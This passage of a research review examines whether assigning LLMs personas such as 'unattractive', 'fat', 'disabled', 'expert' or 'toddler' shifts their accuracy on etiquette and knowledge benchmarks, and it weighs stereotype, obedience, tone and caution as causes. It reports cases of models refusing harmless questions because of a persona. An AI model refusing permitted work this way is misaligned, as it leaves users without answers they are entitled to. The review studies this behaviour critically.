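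These results don't contradict the norm study. In that study, GPT-4o-mini's scores also differed by less than half a point between the man and woman personas, and between the White and Black personas, on both datasets. Sorokovikova's team didn't test beauty, body size or disability.

Some of the remaining variation comes from how a model produces its answer. The team tested Llama 3.1 8B in two ways, using either its written replies or the probability it assigned to each option. Accuracy varied less with the probabilities, with an average standard deviation of 1.3 points, compared with 2.0 for written replies.

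The same paper found clearer bias when the persona described the user. In one experiment, the user stated their sex, gave an answer to an MMLU question and asked whether it was correct. Wherever the difference was significant, the models approved a woman's answer more often than a man's, even when the answer was wrong, a bias that measuring accuracy alone would have hidden.

In another experiment, users asked what salary to request for a job in Denver. Of 400 comparisons between personas, 111 (27.8%) showed significant differences. Expatriates tended to get higher figures than refugees, and men higher figures than women. When Sorokovikova and colleagues combined the traits with the highest and lowest figures, a "Male Asian expatriate" was told to request significantly more than a "Female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. The advice did follow social standing here, at least for sex and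 type of migrant. But a salary request has no correct answer, so the result is evidence of unequal treatment and can't show whether role-playing changes accuracy.

### Experts, laypeople and toddlers

Professional personas are a more direct test of whether prestige helps. In *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the 198 doctoral-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

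No "world-class expert" persona reliably beat the baseline on GPQA, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models did not improve significantly with any expert persona, and there were nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained up to about nine points. In the norm study, the engineer and doctor personas did not reliably outscore the cleaner either.

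Models often scored lower when they played personas with little knowledge. On GPQA, o4-mini was less accurate as a layperson, a young child and a toddler, and GPT-4o was less accurate as a toddler. These results resemble GPT-4o-mini's lower scores with some less valued personas in the norm study, but the toddler prompt describes a four-year-old "who thinks the moon is made of cheese", and the layperson prompt specifies "no special training". A model that plays these roles well should get physics questions wrong, regardless of how socially desirable the roles are. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost ten points higher on GPQA as a young child, which Basil and colleagues regard as a quirk of that model.

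When Gemini 2.5 Flash played a world-class expert from outside the question's field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 attempts (42%), usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. A model can therefore abstain often even when its persona is prestigious.

Two other studies also found little benefit from expert roles. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested six models and found that expert personas lowered MMLU accuracy in all four subject groups, though shorter persona descriptions did less harm. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) covered 38 expert roles and 1,140 open-ended questions. The roles made answers sound more expert but also made them harder to read, and overall quality differed only slightly.

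*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports somewhat better results for expert personas. The researchers tested nine open models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. On 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert, expert personas did not significantly lower scores. The significant average gains came from narrow expert personas that another model wrote for each question, such as "an expert in Minoan civilization". The expert personas that the researchers wrote by hand for each task produced no significant gain on average. The narrower labels may have helped by hinting at the topic of the question.

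The same team treated education as a trait that should affect the score, reasoning that a model playing an uneducated person should do worse than one playing a graduate. Over six levels from "uneducated" to graduate education, each step up added 0.7 points on average, or about 3.5 points over the whole scale, although the graduate persona didn't fit the order. The largest Llama and Gemma models followed the expected order on more than half of the tasks. The smaller models and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant relationship. So a gap similar to the education gap in the norm study appears on other tasks, but a model can produce it by playing the role faithfully.

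Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested 12 names and six favourite colours, which shouldn't affect answers to a mathematics problem. For each model and task, they compared the lowest score among the names, or among the colours, with the no-persona baseline. The drop was significant on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the largest was almost 30 points. Choosing the lowest of six or 12 scores makes a significant drop more likely by chance. But names and colours also lowered scores on average across all tasks and models, and larger models were no more robust. So irrelevant details can lower accuracy as well as change answers. The placebo experiments with house numbers and planets hadn't measured accuracy.

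### Igbo culture, the closest independent test

The Igbo benchmark of Uzor and colleagues comes closest to an independent test of the claim, because it covers cultural knowledge and its personas differ in social standing. They worked with native speakers to write and check questions on subjects such as kinship, food, funerals and proverbs. One question is what it means when a kola nut breaks into exactly five parts. The wrong options are typical misunderstandings, such as a Western assumption or a custom of the neighbouring Yoruba or Hausa.

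The ten personas combine each of five roles with two Nigerian states, Imo and Ebonyi. The professor is a married man who has a doctorate and belongs to "the academic middle class". The married man has only a basic community education and belongs to "the rural farming class". The married woman went to primary school and belongs to the trading class. The widow has vocational training and belongs to the artisan class, and the boy is at secondary school.

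The next table gives each role's accuracy, averaged over both states and three combinations of English and Igbo. It leaves out GPT-OSS 20B, which returned mostly empty replies.

| Model | Professor | Married man | Married woman | Widow | Boy | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.6 | 93.2 | 92.8 | 93.6 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
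| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.0 | 89.4 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.1 | 89.6 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 87.1 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.4 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 77.4 | 80.0 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Lite | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 71.3 | 70.8 | 67.8 | 68.5 | 59.8 |

The personas differ by at most 0.8 points on Gemini and GPT-4o mini. The widest gap is 4.7 points, between the professor and the widow on Llama 3.1 8B. That gap fits the claim that models score higher when they play socially desirable personas, but the pair is a poor test of it because the two differ in sex, marital status, education and class. Among the other six models, the professor scores higher than the widow on two, the same on one and lower on three.

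The professor and the married man are a better comparison, because both are married men and they differ only in education and class. The professor scores higher in four of the seven models and lower in the other three, averaging 0.1 points more. On this test, a large difference in social standing barely affects the score.

Having any persona at all often matters much more than which persona it is. All ten personas significantly lowered the score of AfriqueQwen, a model trained on African languages, and all ten raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B. Nine lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score, and seven raised GPT-4o mini's. In the norm study, every specific social identity similarly raised Gemma's score on EtiCor.

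Uzor and colleagues think that the persona prompt may have made Llama 3.1 8B answer more carefully. Besides assigning an identity, the prompt includes a warning against "generalised Nigerian or African responses". Or the prompt may have changed the valid-answer rate, which they report only for the GPT-OSS models. Llama 3.1 8B often produced broken or repetitive text when it had to write in Igbo.

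Two features of the test make gaps between personas less likely than in the norm study. Every persona prompt states that the person has lived in Igbo culture all their life, so a model is less likely to apply the stereotype that a poor or uneducated person doesn't know the customs. The English questions are also so easy that seven of the eight models score above 96%, so scores can hardly differ between personas. The small gaps are good evidence that models don't generally score higher when they play high-status personas, but a prompt that describes the person only as "a widow" might produce larger gaps.

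The researchers also had each model answer 59 of the questions with an explanation of two to four sentences, without seeing any options, and an Igbo linguist scored the explanations. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time on these questions but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. For Gemini the figures were 97.2% and 26.0%, and no other model exceeded 4.5% on explanations.

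The true difference may be smaller, because there was only one human rater, who was told to give the lower score when in doubt. Even so, the difference is many times larger than any gap between personas. A high multiple-choice score may partly reflect skill at ruling out bad options, and several models' scores also depended on the order of the options. Shuffling the options significantly lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini and Gemini, although no persona significantly affected Gemini's score. The explanations were tested only without personas, so a persona could still affect them.

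### Personality traits

*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) reports results that match the claim's direction for every trait it tested. The researchers gave models high or low levels of the five main personality traits used in psychology, without using persona prompts. They identified neurons (small computing units in the network) whose activity differs between text that expresses a trait strongly and text that expresses it weakly, then strengthened some and suppressed others while the model answered. They tested eight open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions.

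| Trait | Average accuracy, high minus low | Share of comparisons in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +11.2 points | 90.5% |
| Extraversion | +10.4 | 90.5% |
| Agreeableness | +6.5 | 73.8% |
| Conscientiousness | +5.8 | 88.1% |
| Neuroticism | −1.9 | 57.1% |

People generally prefer others to be open, outgoing, agreeable, conscientious and calm, and personas with each of these traits scored higher than their opposites. Chen and colleagues compare the gaps with research on humans, in whom openness goes with intelligence and anxiety interferes with concentration, rather than attributing them to social desirability. The gaps went in the predicted direction in 14 of 19 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, at least that many would match by chance about 3% of the time.

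The intervention is a problem for either interpretation, because changing the neurons evidently affects a model a great deal whatever the trait. All ten settings lowered accuracy on one reasoning benchmark (by 39.5 points for low extraversion) and improved instruction-following by 11 to 15 points. The low settings may simply disrupt the model more. The gaps are too large and too dependent on this method for us to infer what happens when a model is prompted to play a shy person.

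### Which models researchers have tested

Uzor and colleagues class GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash as frontier models, but both are now several generations old. The studies above that compare social identities on questions with gold labels used general-purpose models released in 2025 or earlier, mostly in 2023 and 2024. The Wharton report tested o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025.

More recent papers mostly address different questions. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) gave models irrelevant demographic personas during multi-step tasks, such as querying a database. GPT-4o-mini's performance fell by up to 19% with racial personas, and DeepSeek V3 had similarly large changes. These results extend persona effects to practical work, but the models date from 2024. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (November 2026) cites two much newer models,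 Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but it concerns open-ended tasks rather than questions with a gold label.

Other studies give the persona to the user instead of the model. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), nine models that operate a computer completed fewer tasks when the requests came from particular kinds of users. The drop was about one and a half times as large for seniors as for experts, which may be because experts make clearer requests. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) studies how a model's memory of its user affects its reasoning. It includes statements about the user, such as "I am very attractive" and "I am unattractive", that are close to the norm study's personas.

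*The Personalization Trap* (2025) compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-OSS 20B answered questions about emotions for users who differed in wealth, education or disability. The researchers took the results as support for leaving those traits out of their main analysis, which covered gender, age, religion and ethnicity. This suggests that the omitted traits, which have a fairly clear order of desirability, had little systematic effect, although the check used only ten basic user profiles.

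Newer models may still have these gaps. The gaps were much smaller on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and personas hardly affected Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Igbo questions. But GPT-4o-mini, which is newer than GPT-4-Turbo, still had a clear disability gap in the norm study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined questions because of its role more than a year later.

Researchers also cannot assume that results from one model will hold for another. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how far 57 persona attributes shifted the answers of small open models, including Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3, on questions about opinions and decisions. They then studied how training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect. In 40 of 42 transfers between models, one model's pattern of changes predicted the other's effects less well than a single multiplier for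 all attributes. Allowing the transferred pattern to adjust more removed the significant losses but brought no significant benefit.

The models' persona effects overlapped to some extent. Using one model's effects directly to predict another's removed about half of the squared error compared with assuming no effect. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and their models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Still, if persona effects transfer this imperfectly between models of similar size, a disability gap on GPT-4o-mini is a reason to test a 2026 model for the same gap, but it doesn't predict the size of that gap well.

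## What could cause the gaps, and how to tell the causes apart

Gaps that remain after the checks for refusals, response bias and chance could have several causes. Kamruzzaman and colleagues attribute them to stereotypes, especially the assumption that people with socially desirable traits are more capable. But a model might instead be following an instruction to imitate its persona's abilities, applying caution learned in safety training, simulating how others would treat its persona, or responding to a pleasant or unpleasant word.

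The cause of a gap determines whether the fault is in the model, as with a stereotype, or in the test, as with an instruction to imitate someone's abilities. Causes can also combine, and the gap between thin and fat personas may have a different cause from the gap between able-bodied and disabled ones.

### The beauty halo in people

In 1972, Karen Dion, Ellen Berscheid and Elaine Walster found that people credited attractive strangers with better personalities and expected them to have more success in most areas of life, as Dion recalled in *Stereotyping Based on Physical Attractiveness* (1990). This is the halo effect applied to beauty. Kamruzzaman's team cite the 1972 study to support their ranking of personas.

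In a later review, Eagly and colleagues (1991) found that the effect was moderate on average but varied with the quality people were judging. It was largest for social competence, smaller for intellectual competence and close to zero for honesty and concern for others. Knowing how to behave at dinner is a social skill, so NormAd and EtiCor test the kind of ability for which the human stereotype is strongest.

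*Maxims or Myths of Beauty?* (Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies in which people judged others they had met. For competence at work, the difference in judgments was equivalent to rating 70% of attractive adults and 30% of unattractive ones above average. The actual differences between the two groups were much smaller, equivalent to 52% against 48% for intelligence and 55% against 45% for social skills. These small differences give little reason to expect that a model playing an unattractive person accurately would get table manners wrong.

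The stereotype also appears outside the West. *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects* cites research in which people in 11 world regions saw more attractive faces as more intelligent, sociable and responsible, though it also reports a case where the effect did not always appear.

### From judging a person to playing one

A halo effect could lower a persona's score. The training text would describe attractive people as charming and capable more often than unattractive people, and the model would learn that association. When prompted to be an unattractive person, it would then give the answers it predicts a less capable person would give.

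Good evidence supports the first two steps. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) showed photographs of 462 people to seven open models that accept images. Each person appeared twice, once as photographed and once with a beauty filter. Human raters had found that the filter improved 96% of the faces. The models chose between two descriptions of the person, such as "confident" and "insecure", in 91 scenarios about jobs, character traits and living conditions. The researchers varied the order of the options and collected about seven million answers.

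Across the seven models, the filter made a statistically significant difference in an average of 83.8% of scenarios, based on the individual results, though the abstract gives 86.2%. Either figure is the share of scenarios with a detectable difference, not the share of decisions the filter changed. In 33 scenarios that offered a good and a bad trait, the models produced more than 200 significant differences, and all but four favoured the filtered face.

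Newer models also make strong social judgements. Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, had 34 models rate written profiles of students for likeability on a seven-point scale. Profiles designed to be attractive averaged 6.16, and those designed to be unattractive averaged 2.93. In a follow-up with shorter profiles, models rated the attractive people higher and the unattractive people lower than 198 human raters did. However, the unattractive profiles described people who were aggressive or contemptuous, so low ratings were reasonable. The study also did not cover physical looks.

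In both studies the models judged other people. Neither tested whether a model that judges attractive people to be more capable also answers better when it plays one. To score lower as an unattractive person, a model has to apply its judgment of unattractive people to the persona it is playing, and then give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. A model's stated judgments can also differ from how it answers in a role. GPT-3.5 denied that disability affects mathematical ability but declined mathematics questions when playing a disabled person.

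A direct test of the halo effect would compare a model's judgements of the identities with its own scores when it plays them. Researchers could first give the model no persona and ask which of two dinner guests is more likely to know the local manners, using many pairs drawn from the 34 identities. The answers would rank the identities by assumed skill. If a halo effect causes the gaps, the model should score higher when it plays the identities it ranked higher.

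The forced choice matters because models tend not to express a low opinion. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) asked three small models for their impression of a user. The models leaned heavily towards "warm" and "competent" even when the user's message was written to seem cold or incompetent.

The findings of Eagly and colleagues suggest a second test. If models have absorbed the human stereotype, the gap between the attractive and unattractive personas should be largest on questions about manners, smaller on school subjects and close to zero on questions about honesty. If the prompt's length or format causes the gap, the results should not follow that order.

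### Status should matter more than it does

The halo explanation does not easily account for income and occupation. Psychologists often describe stereotypes with the stereotype content model, a theory that reduces them largely to two dimensions: warmth (how friendly and moral a group seems) and competence (how able and assertive it seems). A group can be high on one and low on the other, so the theory does not sort stereotypes into good and bad, as *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) points out.

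Language models use the same two dimensions. In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) asked three models to list 50 characteristics for each of 87 social categories. Warmth and competence covered 54% of the characteristics from ChatGPT and Mixtral and 63% of those from Llama 3. Covering around 90% took about 14 dimensions, including health, appearance and religious or political beliefs.

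*HumT DumT* (2025) cites an average correlation of 0.9 between competence and status in human stereotypes, with professionals and leaders among the groups that people assume to be competent. In the norm study, except with Mistral, the engineer persona does not clearly outscore the cleaner, and the high-income persona does not clearly outscore the low-income one. We would expect both gaps if models simply gave better answers in the role of people they consider competent.

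Warmth alone doesn't explain the results either. Surveys have often found that people see the rich as competent but cold, which might help explain why the low-income persona does well on questions about manners. But they have also found that people see disabled people as warm but not very competent, and the disabled persona does badly.

### Doing what the template asks

One of the study's three persona templates includes an instruction to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities. If the persona is "a fat person", the instruction gives the model no information about what this person knows, so the model has to guess from body size, with little besides stereotypes to base the guess on.

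Obedience is therefore better seen as a reason for a model to apply the halo stereotype than as a competing explanation. Without an instruction to match a persona's abilities, the same model might never apply it. The other two templates contain milder instructions of the same kind, telling the model to stay true to its role.

The evidence is mixed on whether models obediently match their persona's knowledge. The well-traveled persona has the highest score on each dataset, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that accuracy on other subjects rises with the persona's education. But if models were matching the persona's knowledge, education and travel should affect scores more than body size or beauty. On NormAd, Gemma's gaps are instead larger for beauty (4.0 points) and body size (3.8) than for travel (2.1) and education (almost zero).

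*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) comes closest to a test without the clause. The researchers gave small models about 14,000 MMLU questions under one-sentence personas that differed by only one word, such as "You are a good student" and "You are a bad student". They ended the prompt just before the answer letter and read off the probability of each option, so refusals and unreadable replies could not affect the scores.

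The personas with negative adjectives (bad, dull, stupid, dumb) gave the correct answer a slightly lower probability than those with positive ones, by 0.27 percentage points on average in the main model. That difference was statistically significant, but it hardly affected accuracy. The good student got 272 questions right that the bad student got wrong, and the reverse happened on 245. The resulting accuracy gap of 0.2 percentage points is not statistically significant (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.25). The model lost twice as many correct answers when "White student" replaced "helpful assistant" as when "bad" replaced "good".

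So a word that explicitly describes low ability had almost no effect without an instruction to imitate that ability. This fits the obedience explanation well. But the main model had only 1 billion parameters and got about half the questions right, and a larger model might play a bad student more convincingly.

Poonia and Jain also took questions that a model answered correctly with one persona and incorrectly with another. They copied the internal activity of one part of the network from the correct run into the incorrect one and checked whether this restored the right answer. The parts with the most influence were early layers, which seem to build up the meaning of the persona word, and attention layers in the middle, which pass that meaning on.

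The method shows where a persona takes effect but can't show that a "bad student" suppresses knowledge. The researchers copied activity only on questions that the first persona got right, so any part that carried the persona's influence would tend to restore the correct answer. If they had copied activity from the bad student's run on the 245 questions that only the bad student got right, the same parts might well have restored the correct answer.

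Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried telling models that expertise and education should shape their answers but that irrelevant details should not affect quality. In the two largest models, with at least 70 billion parameters, this and two related methods reduced the harm done by names and favourite colours. In smaller models, the methods did not help and often made things worse. Large models can apparently ignore an irrelevant trait when told to, but nobody has checked whether this works for body size or disability.

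Researchers can easily test for obedience by running each matched pair in three versions: the bare persona, the persona with the ability-mirroring sentence, and the persona with a harmless sentence of similar length, such as a request to write in plain English. If obedience is the cause, the gap should be much larger with the ability-mirroring sentence than in either of the other versions. A fourth version could include an instruction to use everything the model knows, regardless of what the persona would know. Kamruzzaman and colleagues could provide some initial evidence without new experiments by publishing each pair's gap separately for each template.

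### Caution about marginalised identities

Developers train chat models not to demean groups of people. This training may also make a model cautious when a prompt mentions a marginalised identity and then asks for a judgement, even on a harmless subject such as chopsticks. The model might refuse or, if the prompt allows only one word, give the safest answer. On NormAd that could be "neutral", which is wrong for more than two-thirds of the stories.

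Kamruzzaman and colleagues concluded from the uneven refusals that safety training and stereotypes probably both play a part. But caution about particular groups would also produce uneven refusals, so the refusals alone don't show that stereotypes are involved.

The accuracy scores are more informative. Caution would explain why the disabled, dark-skinned and transgender personas score lower with GPT-4o-mini. It would not explain why "an unattractive person" does badly with Gemma, since safety rules don't usually single out unattractive people. If caution were the cause, the Black persona should also score clearly lower, because race is among the most obvious subjects for safety training, but outside Mistral the White and Black personas always differ by less than a point.

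Safety training may even narrow some gaps. Nicolas and Caliskan found that the characteristics ChatGPT and Mixtral listed for social groups were positive on average, while those from a version of Llama 3 without chat training were neutral. The models differ in other ways too, but this suggests that chat training makes models more positive about groups, at least in what they write.

Researchers could test this directly on open models, because developers often release versions from before and after chat training. Caution should produce a gap only in the later version, whereas a stereotype learned from text should already affect the earlier one. Versions without chat training follow instructions poorly, so researchers would have to compare the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no", much as Poonia and Jain did with answer letters.

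Testing personas that separate caution from low regard would also help. "A badly dressed person" has little social prestige but no special protection, so a halo effect should lower that persona's score. "A Sikh person" belongs to a protected group that has no reputation for bad manners, so a lower score is what caution should produce there.

Researchers can also vary how strictly the prompt limits the reply. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which studied how personas lead models to refuse harmless requests, used three levels: prompts that leave the form of the reply open, prompts that partly restrict it and prompts that force a choice. Its tasks included judging whether a text is polite. If a gap on etiquette questions shrinks as the prompt gets stricter, hesitation is part of the cause. If the gap stays the same, the model is choosing different answers.

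### How the act would go for someone like the persona

A model may also answer from the persona's point of view. For example, when a model playing a transgender woman is asked whether it was acceptable for Sarah to accept a dinner invitation, it might answer as if the persona were the guest. In a country where transgender people face hostility, it may then answer "no" because the hosts could treat her badly. The gold label is about people in general, so this answer counts as an error.

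GPT-4o-mini's results on NormAd provide some support. Kamruzzaman and colleagues reported its accuracy in six countries, as a difference in percentage points from its no-persona baseline:

| Country | Transgender man | Transgender woman |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | −22.13 | −21.45 |
| Iran | −19.23 | −17.03 |
| Iraq | −15.21 | −16.78 |
| Australia | −3.45 | +2.34 |
| USA | −2.45 | −1.23 |
| France | +3.67 | −2.10 |

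The researchers suggest that the large drops may reflect how unwelcoming these countries are to transgender people rather than a low estimate of their abilities. If so, the drops come from the model answering a different question from the one in the benchmark, not from bias in the usual sense.

The comparison has a serious weakness, however, because it measures every country against 58.03%, the model's accuracy over all 75 countries, instead of its accuracy in that country. If GPT-4o-mini scores 45% on the Saudi stories without a persona, more than half of the Saudi drop has nothing to do with the transgender persona. NormAd has only about 35 stories per country, so a 22-point drop is about eight stories, and a country's score can easily be eight points too high or too low by chance. The researchers also chose these six countries from 75. Comparing the transgender personas with "a man" and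 "a woman" on the same Saudi, Iranian and Iraqi stories would show how much of the drop comes from the transgender personas.

Even if we take the figures at face value, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Iraq explain little of the overall result. GPT-4o-mini scores 7.0 points below its baseline when playing a transgender man. If every country has about the same number of stories, these three account for only about 0.8 of those points, and the other 72 must average a drop of about 6.5. For hostile countries to explain the whole drop, about 28 of the 75 would need drops as large as those in these three, with no change in the rest.

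Perspective could affect other personas too. A model playing a physically disabled person may judge customs such as standing to greet an elder or sitting on the floor by what that person can do. Perspective seems less likely to explain gaps for fat or unattractive personas, because weight and looks have no obvious bearing on customs such as which hand to eat with.

Changing who the story is about would test whether perspective is the cause. One version of the prompt could state that the character is an ordinary local resident, not the persona. Another could ask whether the act would be acceptable if the persona did it. If perspective is the cause, the gap should shrink in the first version and grow in the second. The model should also wrongly answer "no" to "yes" stories mainly in countries that are hostile to the persona's group. If the model is instead playing a person with poor social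 skills, it should make mistakes in both directions, and in France as well as in Saudi Arabia.

### The words themselves

Adding text to a prompt can change a model's accuracy, whatever the text says. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* reports that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with an expert one. The researchers suggest that a persona shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. Every persona also lowered AfriqueQwen's score in the Igbo test by Uzor and colleagues.

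An effect like this can't by itself explain a gap between two personas, because both prompts contain the extra text. To produce a gap, the words would have to differ in a way that affects the answers, and the most obvious difference is tone. "Unattractive" and "fat" are unpleasant words, which might make a model more likely to answer "no" even if it doesn't associate being fat with knowing less.

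If that were all, the gaps should be larger on EtiCor, where a small shift from "yes" to "no" lowers the score more than it does on NormAd. But over the five pairs that best fit the claim (beauty, body size, disability, skin tone and social class), the gaps for Gemma and GPT-4o-mini average 2.4 points on NormAd and only 1.3 on EtiCor. An unpleasant word could still lower scores on NormAd by pushing the model towards "neutral".

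Tone also explains the results for some pairs better than others. "Low-income" and "cleaner" are plain descriptions and don't lower the models' scores, but "physically disabled" is also a plain description, and it has the largest gap of all with GPT-4o-mini.

Researchers could test whether the gap comes from the adjective's tone or from the person it describes by attaching the adjective to something else. The model would play "a person with a fat cat" or "a person with a thin cat", and "a person in an unattractive room" or "a person in an attractive room". If the gap is as large when the adjective describes the cat or the room as when it describes the person, tone is enough to explain it. Researchers could also keep the description of the person and change only its tone, for example by comparing "fat" with "overweight" and "plus-size".

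### Why looks and not income?

In the norm study, gaps appear for looks, body size, disability and skin tone, but not for income or occupation. A good explanation has to account for both the gaps and their absence. The next table averages each pair's gap over both datasets for Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, the two models whose figures are least in doubt. The other columns give the predictions of four of the explanations. A plus means the first persona should score higher, a zero means there should be little difference, and a question mark means the explanation makes no clear prediction. These predictions are judgements, and some are debatable.

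| Pair | Average gap | Competence stereotype | Stereotype about manners | Unpleasant wording | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin / fat | +3.0 | + | + | + | + |
| Able-bodied / physically disabled | +2.8 | + | ? | 0 | + |
| Woman / man | +2.2 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |
| Attractive / unattractive | +1.8 | + | + | + | 0 |
| Light-skinned / dark-skinned | +1.1 | + | ? | 0 | + |
| Upper-class / lower-class | +0.6 | + | + | + | 0 |
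| White / Black | +0.2 | + | ? | 0 | + |
| Engineer / cleaner | −0.7 | + | ? | 0 | 0 |
| High income / low income | −0.9 | + | ? | 0 | 0 |

A stereotype about general competence should best explain the gaps for occupation and income, but it fits those results least well. Safety training doesn't explain the gap between attractive and unattractive personas or why the woman outscores the man, and it predicts a racial gap that doesn't appear. Wording explains why personas described in rude words score low, but it doesn't explain the disability gap.

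The gaps could come from stereotypes about manners in particular, and no result clearly contradicts this explanation. People assume that attractive people are socially at ease, and many assume that women know more about etiquette than men. Engineers and the rich have a reputation for ability or success, but not especially for tact. However, the explanation makes no firm prediction for five of the nine pairs, and one can invent a reason afterwards for almost any result. To test it properly, researchers would have to record how the model rates each group's manners before looking at the scores.

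It also can't explain all the gaps. GPT-3.5 lost far more accuracy as a disabled person on exam questions, where manners are irrelevant, so the disability gap probably comes partly from a broader assumption about ability. The drops for the transgender personas may be partly due to a difference in perspective. The gaps for looks and body size most likely arise because the models have learned a stereotype about social skill and the templates prompt them to apply it, but the tone of the words remains a serious alternative explanation.

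One experiment could distinguish between those two explanations. It would use the beauty and body-size pairs, apply each adjective either to the person or to a room or cat, and include or omit the sentence about knowledge and abilities. That makes 16 prompts per story. With six wordings of the template, NormAd's 2,633 stories would require about 253,000 replies per model, slightly fewer than Kamruzzaman's team collected from each model on the same stories. A gap that appears for rooms or cats as well as people would point to tone. A gap that appears only for people, and only with the sentence about abilities, would point to a stereotype that the model applies when prompted to. If the gap appears for people even without that sentence, the model is applying the stereotype without being prompted to, which is the bias the researchers believe they found.

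## Measuring cultural knowledge without the persona effect

Persona effects can change how two models compare. In Kamruzzaman and colleagues' results, GPT-4o-mini leads Gemma 2 on EtiCor by 18.64 points without a persona (73.64% against 55.00%), but by an average of only 6.05 points with personas (72.12% against 66.07%). The lead also varies with the persona's identity, from 5.3 points when both models play a transgender man to 11.3 when both play a man.

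Both averages depend on more than what the models know about etiquette. Without a persona, Gemma scores 55%, less than the 58% it would get by always answering "yes". But it scores 68% as a well-traveled person, which requires some ability to tell good manners from bad. Without the persona, a strong tendency to answer "no" could hide that ability. Gemma would score 55% if it accepted 27% of the acceptable sentences and 6.5% of the unacceptable ones. If the persona raised those rates to 78% and 45%, it would score 68%, but d′, which measures how well it distinguishes the two kinds of sentence, would be 0.9 in both cases. We can't tell from the published figures whether this happened, and the baseline may also come from a smaller sample of sentences.

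The average with personas includes the points GPT-4o-mini loses when it plays a disabled or transgender person, which come from its response to those identities rather than from gaps in its knowledge. The average also depends on which identities the researchers chose. With fewer transgender personas and more professions, the same model would have a higher average.

On NormAd, GPT-4o-mini leads Gemma by half a point without a persona, but Gemma leads by an average of 1.1 points with one. Gemma scores higher under 23 of the 34 personas and GPT-4o-mini under the other 11. Gemma leads when both models play an attractive person but trails when both play an unattractive one. Leads this small could be due to chance, but many leaderboards would still rank one model above the other.

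### Three things a test can measure

Someone testing a model may want to know which norms it has learned, how well it applies the norms of a stated culture, or how much an irrelevant identity changes its answers. Each question needs a different prompt.

| What to measure | Prompt | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of norms | No persona; the country but not the norm; several wordings | Balanced accuracy |
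| Adaptation to a stated culture | No persona; the country and its norm | Balanced accuracy, and the gain over the country alone |
| Effect of an irrelevant identity | Matched pairs and control personas; everything else unchanged | Gap between the two personas, and how many answers change |

The first two are easy to confuse, but comparing them helps show why a model fails. If it does well only when the prompt states the norm, it probably hasn't learned the norm or can't retrieve it. A model that does badly in both cases has trouble with the task itself. A stricter test of adaptation would state a made-up norm that contradicts the real one, so that the model couldn't answer from memory.

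A low score doesn't always mean that the model lacks the knowledge. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compares English questions that name the culture with local-language questions that don't. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names when the prompt didn't name the culture. A test of knowledge should therefore name the country.

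*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that a model's answers can vary while its stored knowledge stays the same. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B questions about common misconceptions, each on behalf of a user with one of 18 identities, such as Hindu or unemployed. Accuracy differed by up to 3.8% between identities. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is true. The probe's accuracy was between 86% and 87% for every identity.

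That figure is an average over the ten most informative parts of the network, which hides some variation. The identities also belonged to users, not to the model. But researchers could use the same method on role-playing personas. If a probe worked equally well for the thin and fat personas on NormAd while their scores differed, lost knowledge probably wouldn't explain the difference.

Zhang and colleagues summarise the effect of identity as the average distance between each identity's score and the mean of all the scores. For GPT-4o-mini's 34 personas on NormAd, this distance is 1.4 points. The measure is useful for comparing models, but it treats scores above and below the mean the same way, so it can't show whether the socially desirable personas score higher.

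### Should a persona change the answer?

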